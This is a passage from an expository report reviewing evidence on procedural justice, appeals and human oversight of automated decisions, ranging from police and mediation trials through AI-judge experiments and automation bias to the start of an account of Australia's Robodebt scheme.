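Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments in other settings had already shown causation, and that police forces had enough evidence to go ahead with reform. Posch gave a more technical reply in a London School of Economics doctoral thesis, using *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Posch applied it to a Scottish police trial and to several randomised experiments with online volunteers in Britain and the United States, and concluded that procedural justice has a central causal role.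 Researchers can randomise what an officer does but usually not how fair a person perceives it to be, so the estimate depends on assuming that nothing else affects both the perception and the outcome. One of Posch's experiments was designed to relax that assumption, but it also used online volunteers, whose situation is very different from that of people who have actually lost something.

Reviews of the literature tend to support the critics on whether perceived fairness affects compliance. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger found only a weak direct link between the two, and it disappeared when they considered only studies that followed people over time. The link between perceived fairness and legitimacy was stronger. In *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, David Thacher adds that there is little evidence that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes. He also warns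 that a tactic's success in making people comply does not make it right, so it still needs moral scrutiny.

### Courtesy at the roadside

Police in Queensland, Australia, took part in the first randomised field trial of procedural justice. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to run as usual or to use a script (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*). The usual stop averaged 20 seconds and included little beyond instructions for the breathalyser (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). Officers with the script told drivers they had been chosen at random, talked about road deaths, invited questions and thanked them for their time.

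Officers handed out about 21,000 questionnaires, 300 at each scripted operation and 400 at each ordinary one, but few drivers returned them. Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to say their views on drink-driving had changed. They were slightly more satisfied with the officer (*d* = 0.18) and reported slightly more compliance with the officer's instructions (*d* = 0.07). With a *d* of 0.07, a driver who heard the script would report more compliance than one who did not about 52% of the time.

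These effects are small, but the treatment was also small and cheap. The design does not show which part of the script worked. Hearing an officer read out the number of people killed by drunk drivers may be enough to change a driver's views on drink-driving, even if the driver does not feel heard or respected.

Scottish researchers then repeated the trial with Police Scotland during a road-safety campaign in December 2013, according to SCCJR's *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*. Officers gave drivers similar messages and a leaflet. The messages did not increase drivers' trust in the police or their belief that the police were legitimate, and drivers in the experimental group were, if anything, less satisfied with their stop than the others. The researchers found that poor communication within the force had led to misunderstandings and that officers had not delivered the treatment as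 planned. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether respectful treatment works, but it suggests that an organisation cannot produce respect by issuing a script, particularly if its staff do not understand why they are reading it. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions profile, *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial*, rates the original programme "Promising".

In a third trial, Sahin and colleagues (2017) studied 458 drivers whom Turkish police had stopped for speeding. Drivers who received fairer treatment thought better of that stop, but not of traffic police in general. This is roughly what we would expect if, as Nagin and Telep argue, a lifetime of influences shapes people's opinions of the police. It is a problem for the group-value model, which depends on people drawing a wider conclusion from how one official treats them.

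In 2017 Queensland police sent an extra letter with speeding fines to 8,209 drivers caught by cameras, and the fine alone to 7,946 others. The letter explained how officials set speed limits, what speeding does and how the state spends the fines. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who received it were 11% less likely to get another speeding fine, according to official records rather than drivers' own reports. The researchers found no effect on younger drivers, or on other traffic offences in either age group, so only one of four comparisons showed a benefit. The letter gave drivers reasons but no hearing, and its warnings about road deaths may have produced the effect. But if the result holds up, an authority can get some of the benefit of explaining itself by letter, without an official present.

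### Five days of police training

Policing crime hot spots involves more conflict than giving breath tests. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial on 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers randomly assigned the streets and 28 patrol officers to two conditions. Half the officers took a 40-hour course on letting people speak, staying neutral, showing respect and acting from trustworthy motives. The others had half a day of training on hot-spot tactics. The trial lasted nine months in each city.

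Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions. The trained officers behaved more fairly overall (*d* = 0.39) and were much less often disrespectful (*d* = −0.51). They also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other officers' streets. The drop in arrests could explain some of that fall, because police officers write the crime reports and an arrest normally produces one. Calls from the public, which don't depend on officers' paperwork, fell by 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weisburd and colleagues reply that recorded crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests.

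The researchers also surveyed residents of the streets before and after the trial. Residents of the trained officers' streets became less likely than those on the other streets to say that police harassed people (*d* = −0.47) or used too much force (*d* = −0.34). Views of whether the police were fair or legitimate hardly differed between the two groups. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the usual theory that fair treatment leads people to see the police as more legitimate.

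This is evidence against the theory but does not refute it. With survey results from about 118 streets, the trial could estimate *d* for legitimacy only to within about 0.36 in either direction, so a moderate improvement or decline remains possible. Trained officers also did only about half of the policing on their streets, and many of the residents surveyed may never have spoken to one. The drop in perceived harassment is hard to interpret because residents may have been responding to the officers' better manners or to the police arresting far fewer of their neighbours.

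### Mediation in Liberian towns

A trial in Liberia measured whether people got on better with each other, which none of the police trials did. The country's civil wars, which ended in 2003, had displaced most of the population and destroyed land records, and families came home to find other people farming their plots. Courts were expensive and often corrupt. The government and the United Nations ran a campaign to teach ordinary residents to negotiate and mediate. *How to promote order and property rights under weak rule of law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2013) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 86 of 246 towns to receive the campaign. Trainers ran eight-day workshops for more than 12,000 people, about 15% of adults in those towns.

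The researchers interviewed nearly 5,500 residents about a year later. People in the trained towns had as many land disputes as people in the other towns, but they were 29% less likely to have an unresolved one and 32% less likely to have one in which somebody had burned a building or spoiled crops. These reductions amount to only 2 and 1.3 percentage points, because most people had no dispute. Disputes about money showed no clear improvement. The training seems to have helped people who never attended, since the trainees' own disputes could not easily account for such a large effect.

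The workshops also had unwanted effects. Trials by ordeal, in which suspects undergo something dangerous to prove their innocence, and killings of supposed witches rose by 5.6 percentage points from a base of 1.9%, equivalent to about five of the 86 towns. The statistical evidence for this rise is weak, but the harm is extreme. Residents reported 32% more fights, a category that seems to have included heated arguments, and town leaders reported 70% more disputes between young people and elders. Blattman and colleagues think the workshops encouraged people to raise old grievances and young people to challenge authority. In the published version, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) describe the rise in nonviolent disagreements as weak.

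Open conflict can increase without a loss of cohesion. A young man who put up with an elder's ruling for years and now disputes it has made a claim, in Felstiner and colleagues' sense. A society can be peaceful because people are afraid to complain. But the confidence to dispute rulings may also have led some towns to punish people outside the law, which suggests that helping a community enforce its judgements can be dangerous if no court protects the accused.

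*Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2018) reports results from three years after the training. About 48% of land disputes in the other towns involved threats, property destruction or violence. The share in trained towns was 19 percentage points (41%) lower, though the size of the difference is uncertain because only 353 people in the survey had a land dispute. Trained towns no longer resolved more disputes than the others, perhaps because they had already worked through the backlog from the war. Their residents also felt slightly less secure in their property, especially those without political connections. Hartman and colleagues suspect that informal mediation favours people who already have influence.

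All of these results rely on residents' self-reports, and people who attended eight days of training on avoiding violence may be reluctant to admit to violence. Hartman and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all of the results, because residents of trained towns did not repeat all of the course's messages to interviewers.

The trial is the best evidence that changing how people handle grievances can reduce their use of force against each other, which is close to what social cohesion means. But it gives little support to the idea that people need an official who answers to them. The mediators were neighbours and relatives, and trainers told people to keep small disputes out of court. It is also unclear whether being heard caused the improvement. Three years later, the researchers found signs that people controlled their anger better and disapproved more of violence, but no change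 in norms about empathy or bias. The programme was expensive. It had a $1.2 million grant, and the researchers estimated that it paid for itself only if preventing one violent dispute was worth twice an average Liberian's annual income.

### Being heard and still losing

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value a hearing that cannot change the result. They set work targets for students. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, even though their opinion could not change the target. Those who spoke beforehand judged it fairest. People therefore seem to value both being heard and having influence, at least when the decision is a work target in a laboratory experiment.

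Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried something similar with an AI interviewer. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three policies, including a $30 minimum wage, and then told all of them that the decision had gone against them. The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group had earlier given the AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions, one saw a chart of where other participants stood and listened to recordings of them describing their experiences, one did both, and one did neither.

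| Effect, in standard deviations | Interview alone | Chart and recordings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 (*p* = .06) |
| Trusted the outcome | No clear effect | 0.71 |
| Understood how the decision came about | No clear effect | 0.77 |
| Willing to go along with the decision | No clear effect | 0.34 (*p* = .06) |

Speaking to the interviewer made people feel heard but did not clearly make them trust the outcome, whereas hearing from other people did. This suggests that a chance to speak may not bring acceptance by itself, and that people who lose want to know why others disagreed with them.

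The chart and recordings raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview, 0.53 less than among people who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and took defeat harder. One participant who had been interviewed but had not seen the chart said that if the vote went the right way, "they must have listened", and otherwise they had not. An institution that invites people to tell their story may raise their expectations and then disappoint them if it refuses them.

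The study has limits. The votes decided nothing, and the researchers chose which participants appeared on the chart so that the majority always disagreed with the person viewing it. The comparison group saw only the result, and almost any explanation would improve on that. Seeing the chart increased people's respect for the others but did not make them noticeably more curious about them or more willing to talk to them. Losing a vote on the minimum wage also differs from losing one's own benefit, because everyone on the losing side of a vote is in the same position and the result does not depend on facts about the individual that could be wrong.

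### What carries over to benefits and credit

The six explanations of how officials might support cohesion have very unequal evidence behind them:

| Explanation | Best evidence | How far it supports a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| A respectful hearing shows people that they matter | Police trials and laboratory experiments | Trials show better opinions of an encounter or of police conduct. Effects on trust in the institution are small or absent. |
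| A way to settle disputes replaces revenge | The Liberian trial | Good support for less violence, but neighbours did the mediating |
| People accept rulers whom they can remove | Surveys of election losers | Correlation only |
| People who can complain stay and take part | Soss's interviews and survey data | Correlation only |
| Blame falls on the official and spares the institution | None of these studies | Untested here |
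| Officials fit the rule to the person | None of these studies | Untested here |

The only explanations backed by trials concern how officials or neighbours treat people. Trials will probably never test the explanations about removing officials, because researchers cannot randomly assign resignations. Evidence that being able to replace officials matters will have to come from comparing places or periods, which may also differ in other ways.

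Studies of police stops and land disputes also give only indirect evidence about refused benefits or loans. A breath test delays a sober driver by a few minutes, while a family refused a benefit may lose its home. Courtesy could matter more to the family because they have reason to scrutinise the decision, or less because they need the money. Liberian farmers, like Ellickson's ranchers, have to keep living next to each other, whereas an applicant and a lender do not. Soss's interviews are the closest match, but they compare programmes that differed in much more than how staff treated people.

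None of these trials recorded whether the people who felt better treated had been right in the first place. For redress, this is the most important gap, because without that information the results cannot rule out Goffman's suspicion that a courteous hearing only consoles people.

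## Experiments on people who receive and people who review automated decisions

The field trials of police stops and mediation involved only human decision-makers. Researchers have mostly used online experiments to test whether it matters that software makes a decision, which let them keep a case the same and change only who or what decides it. In some, participants imagine receiving the decision or judge it on somebody else's behalf. In others, they take the role of an official who checks the software's work.

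A serious drawback of these experiments is that nobody in them loses a home or a job, and most participants spend a few minutes on a written scenario before rating how fair it seems. A high rating is not evidence of redress, because a procedure can seem fair and still leave a wrong decision in place. The ratings show which arrangements people say they would accept, including some that would do little to help them.

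### Human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. He loses in all of them. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

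On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. That is about a third of a standard deviation, so if one person who read about the human judge and one who read about the algorithm were picked at random, the first would give the higher rating roughly 59% of the time.

In the second experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points, and reasoning that an outsider could follow raised them by 0.30. The hearing helped even when John had to speak to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm.

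| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Neither a hearing nor clear reasoning narrowed the gap when both the human and the algorithm provided it. The human's lead was 0.65 points with a hearing and 0.52 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap closed only when an algorithm that offered both safeguards was compared with a human who offered neither. A government could cite this result to justify replacing officials who decide on paper and never explain themselves, but not officials who already listen and give reasons.

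Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, how well the judge understood John, and whether John would feel he had been able to speak. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, compared with 12% for understanding and 2% for the chance to speak. These estimates fit poorly with the group-value model, which implies that being understood and heard should matter most. But the participants were guessing at John's feelings. The researchers also had to assume, without being able to test it, that beliefs and fairness ratings have no common cause beyond those they adjusted for. A dislike of robot judges, for example, could lower someone's ratings on every question.

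If beliefs about accuracy do drive the gap, it might shrink as software improves, but people may disagree about what an accurate judgement is. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent even when the defendant was portrayed sympathetically, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Whether a litigant would prefer the model or the judges might depend on whether they had the law on their side or needed mercy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so later models may behave differently.

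### A human who barely looks

Most real systems keep a person involved, so Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a third arrangement, in which a human sees the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. They ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human gave the case minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair but viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones.

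These experiments confirm that the gap still existed in 2026, but they make it less useful as a guide to policy. The officials Wagner describes, who approve a computer's result within seconds, would apparently earn their institution almost full credit for fairness. To avoid complaints, an agency could add a signature to each decision without correcting any of them. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing": nominal oversight could legitimise a badly flawed algorithm.

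Better reasons are a more promising way to close the gap, because an applicant can use them to find a mistake. Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach (2026) found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer. But a reason can sound fair without being useful. Aisha, the imaginary mortgage applicant, might well have been satisfied with the bank's true statement that $5,000 more income would have been enough.

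Language models can now conduct the kind of hearing that people who read about John Smith in 2020 and 2021 had to imagine. Fulay and colleagues' AI interviewer made people feel heard but did not clearly make them trust a decision that went against them. The two studies measured different things, since a person may call a procedure fair and still distrust its result. Together they suggest that an AI hearing may do less for people who have one and lose than for people who read about one.

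### What people want from an appeal

Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. For people refused a loan, the type and speed of the review mattered more than who carried it out.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, studied why people prefer human reviewers. Their theory is that people want to improve their chances and think a human is easier to influence. As the theory predicts, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. This motive has little to do with dignity or equal standing. It also adds to the worry about who benefits from appeals, since a reviewer who is easy to influence may overturn right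 decisions as well as wrong ones, and may do so more often for articulate people.

Yurrita et al. (2023) separately varied explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest, three safeguards that people often group together. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a bank customer who was refused a loan. Some versions explained how each fact had affected the decision and what would have changed it. In some, a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision whenever its confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to appeal, could send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a new person to decide on the same information.

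Explanations strongly improved ratings of how well the bank had informed Kim, and a chance to contest strongly improved ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one. The two forms of appeal did about equally well overall, although an exploratory analysis suggested that participants saw the human reviewer as more ethical.

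Participants disliked the procedure less when it offered an appeal, but they still did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 for the appeal with new information and −0.65 for the appeal with a new human. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome stayed below −1 in all three versions.

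The finding on oversight seems to contradict the 2026 experiments on judges, where almost nominal human involvement made such a difference. The most likely reason is that the human judge had the final say in every case, while the loan employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure, so Kim's refusal may never have reached a person. The loan experiment was also much smaller, with about 11 people for each of its 24 versions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

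### Why job seekers value an appeal

People might want an appeal because it corrects mistakes or because being offered one shows respect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, designed an experiment to distinguish these motives. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which of each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in six ways, including the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

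| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first, then a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
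| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the value job seekers placed on an appeal hardly changed whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than about 3 points. If people want appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value an appeal more when there are more mistakes. An appeal that corrected 80% of wrongful rejections would help 8 of every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 24 at the highest. The job seekers valued cutting wrongful rejections by 20 in 100 at 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each applicant spared. At that rate, the appeal should have been worth about 11 points at the lowest error rate and 34 at the highest.

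Error correction alone does not explain the job seekers' choices, whatever success rate they had in mind. If they expected an appeal to correct only one wrongful rejection in ten, its value would rise by about 3 points between the lowest and highest error rates, which fits the result. But the appeal would then be worth only 1 to 4 points, not 15.6.

A simpler explanation is that participants did not make this calculation. They were paid £0.84 on average, at about £10.22 an hour, which implies that they spent around five minutes on the survey. Someone comparing eight pairs of systems at that speed may count an appeal in a system's favour without considering how many errors it could correct. Wang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, and the study's design does not support a much stronger conclusion.

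The results for human involvement are more troubling for redress. When AI screens applicants first and a human chooses among those who pass, applicants the AI wrongly rejects never reach the human. Job seekers still valued this arrangement almost as much as having a human decide after hearing the AI's suggestions. Some may have misread the short description on the screen. Others may have liked the idea of a human decision without noticing that wrongly rejected applicants would never get one.

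Job seekers valued the bias audit least, although Huq prefers audits to individual appeals. Audits may still work well, since an audit could help many applicants who never learn of it. But the result suggests that an institution replacing appeals with audits would have trouble persuading applicants that audits were as good for them.

All these participants evaluated an appeal described to them. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways for users to appeal automated content moderation decisions with a system that offered no appeal. No design made users think the decisions were fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In the appeals they wrote, users objected to the particular decision, but also to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the aim of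 moderating content.

An appeal form cannot settle those wider objections, which might explain why it didn't improve users' opinions. Social media users may also have started with a lower opinion of the company than job seekers have of an unnamed employer. Either way, the experiment is a reason not to treat the popularity of a promised appeal as evidence that people will be satisfied when they use it.

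### Discrimination that provokes less anger

People who prefer human decision-makers may still be less angry when software treats somebody badly. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) tested this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, with participants who included online volunteers and technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

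This matters for the stage that Felstiner and colleagues call blaming. If a recruiter rejects a woman, she may suspect that he dislikes hiring women, so she has someone to accuse. If software rejects her, she may see the rejection as a technical fault or as nobody's doing, and she may never form a grievance even though the injury is the same.

Most participants in these studies were judging discrimination against other people, and anger on a stranger's behalf may differ from anger about one's own rejection. Participants were also told that discrimination had taken place, which an applicant seldom knows. The studies therefore give good evidence that observers blame companies less, but weaker evidence about how often victims stay silent. The effect on observers still matters because journalists, voters and jurors are observers too, and many people rely on them to take up a complaint.

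Judging algorithms more leniently than people could be reasonable if intent makes discrimination worse. It is less reasonable to extend that leniency to the company, which is accountable for its choice of tool whether or not anyone involved was prejudiced.

### How automation bias develops

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system in place of checking its results. It can develop in an official who starts out careful:

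1. The software recommends a decision, and its recommendations are usually right.
2. The official compares them with the files and repeatedly finds nothing wrong.
3. With more cases waiting, the official spends less time on checks that seem pointless.
4. When the software is wrong, the official misses a problem that it did not flag, or follows its advice even though the file contradicts it. Psychologists call these errors of omission and commission.
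5. The official gets less practice at deciding unaided, and so becomes worse at recognising the software's mistakes.

This can happen to conscientious people. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases. An official who thoroughly checks 50 random cases has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. If a better version is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, that chance rises to 78%. Better software harms fewer people, but it also gives the official less reason to look for those it does harm.

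Deferring to software is a bias only when an official does it despite good evidence that the software is wrong. An official who makes more mistakes than the software is right to follow it most of the time.

Green (2022) reviews evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concludes that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is right, so they both follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk-assessment tools, typically to detain people the tools would have released. In many cases they have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

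A reviewer may be no more likely to correct a wrong decision (*s*, in the terms used earlier for appeals) than to overturn a right one (*f*). Review then reduces errors only if more than half of the decisions are wrong.

Green also cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. This is only one case, but it shows that people can sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes in real work, as Wanda Taylor did when she doubted Tenant Tracker's report.

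### What 41 oversight policies assume

Governments have nevertheless made human oversight a central safeguard. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts from around the world and sorted them into three groups.

Twenty policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Green agrees with Wagner that an institution can escape such a rule by having a person approve each result. Many of these policies also let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but that puts the burden on someone who has already suffered harm and may not know about the right or be able to use it.

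Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, including all ten that Green examined on American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare. The developer of the COMPAS tool, for instance, encourages staff to override its scores when their professional judgement differs. Green argues that allowing people to override scores does not make them able to do it well.

The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the software, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information. He argues that each is either unhelpful or very hard to achieve. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

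Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad algorithms look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the technology had not failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the investigators' position well, although they could have checked the match more carefully.

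Green makes a strong case against relying on officials as a general check on algorithms, but a weaker one against appeals. In most of the experiments he cites, people judge a prediction with roughly the same information that the algorithm had, and no affected person tells them what is wrong. Someone who hears Aisha's appeal would have her statement that she has repaid the car loan, and a receipt to compare with the file. Green doubts that human intervention after an objection improves most decisions, but he supports this with the same evidence about overrides. Researchers would need to test reviewers who receive specific objections, some true and some false, before extending his conclusion to appeals.

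### Officials and professionals under test

Many laboratory studies of automation bias use students or online volunteers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments whose participants included civil servants. Participants decided on teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction, which came from an algorithm for some and from a human expert for others. This comparison distinguishes deference to machines in particular from a general willingness to take advice.

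Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in their first experiment, with 605 people, or their second, with 904. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. It could leave some people worse off than they would be without oversight, because reviewers would question the software's mistakes about one group and accept the same mistakes about another.

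The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, public exposure of a failure can improve later decisions. But civil servants may differ from the public in other ways, or may have been careful to give unprejudiced answers in a survey. The researchers did not test comparable officials before the scandal, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

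People who trust algorithms no more than experts may still fail to check either one properly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested more directly whether reviewers stop a biased system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

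The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals' own preferences still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness.

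This is some of the best evidence on reviewers, because the participants did similar work in their real jobs and the researchers knew which advice was biased. It suggests that an applicant's treatment depends more on which system the employer buys than on who supervises it. But the applicants were fictional, so none of them could complain. A lender who knows that a refused applicant may demand reasons might examine the AI's advice more closely. The experiment also measured discrimination across many choices, and a reviewer can hardly see such a pattern in one file. It doesn't show how well the same professionals would detect an error in a file, such as a debt the applicant doesn't owe or a conviction that belongs to someone else.

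### Advice and explanations from language models

Most of the evidence in Green's survey comes from systems that gave a score or a short recommendation. More recent experiments have studied the kind of advice language models give, and mostly confirm the older warnings.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs with a simulated AI adviser whose racial preferences resembled those estimated for real language models. Without the adviser, or with one that had no racial preference, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. When the adviser favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

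Reviewers in this experiment deferred much more than Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's work would suggest, perhaps partly because the researchers had matched the CVs for quality. When candidates are about equally good, following the adviser does the employer little harm, and a tired reviewer may welcome anything that settles the choice. But close choices are common in hiring, and a small bias that decides most of them can exclude many people from one group. An appeal would be unlikely to expose the pattern, because no single rejection would look clearly wrong.

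Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations changed how fair people thought an AI was, and that people who thought it fairer tended to follow its advice more readily. The explanations did not help them tell which recommendations were correct. An explanation that satisfies a reviewer can therefore weaken the review.

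Language models increase this risk because they can write fluent explanations for wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

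The result on sources suggests that a bank could improve its reviews by showing Aisha's reviewer the loan statement itself, not only a model's explanation of why her debts are too high. This would help most with false entries and least with disputed scores, because facts are easier to check than a judgement about somebody's prospects. It would also slow the reviewer down, which an institution that uses AI to save staff time may not want.

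### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, under which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it and then obtain public approval. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms run without people.

The agency would first show that the use is not one that society should prohibit outright. It would then consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision requires:

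| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Unreliable algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to supervise an algorithm would have to show that they can. He suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers, then tests on the staff who would do the job, and continued monitoring once the system is in use. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

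The proposal puts responsibility on the managers who choose a system, which fits the evidence that reviewers rarely make up for a bad system. Public approval is a less reliable safeguard. A council may approve a harsh fraud detector if voters dislike the people it flags, much as the politicians in Maskin and Tirole's model make popular decisions they know are wrong. Approval also comes before anyone has a grievance, so anyone the system wrongly refuses still needs an appeal.

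An agency could use the same kind of test on its appeals. It could give its reviewers 100 realistic practice appeals, 50 against decisions it knew were wrong and 50 against decisions it knew were right. If the reviewers overturned 40 of the wrong decisions and 5 of the right ones, *s* would be 0.8 and *f* would be 0.1. Nobody can work out these figures from published reversal rates. The agency would have to mix the practice appeals with real ones, because staff who know they are being tested are likely to take more care.

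## What inquiries and court cases found

Reviewers who can spot a wrong decision may still be unable to stop an institution from making more. In 2017 an Australian tribunal set aside a debt that a government department had calculated with software, and explained why the method was unlawful. The department accepted the result in that case but kept using the method for another 32 months. The scheme, known as Robodebt, is one of five scandals in which people tried to overturn computer-generated findings about them. The others concern unemployment benefits in Michigan, home care in Arkansas, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and the accounts of British post offices.

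### Averaging a year's wages

The Department of Human Services began Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's entitlement depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's records, which came from employers, gave only a total for the year or the period of employment. If that total did not match what a recipient had reported, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes years later. When people did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the software spread the total evenly over the period and recalculated every payment.

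In an invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Ben has the same employer all year. He earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and in the other 13 he earns nothing and claims the benefit, correctly receiving A$6,500. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this to A$1,000 a fortnight, an income at which the benefit would be only A$100. It therefore calculates that he was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends him a demand for A$5,200, although he owes nothing.

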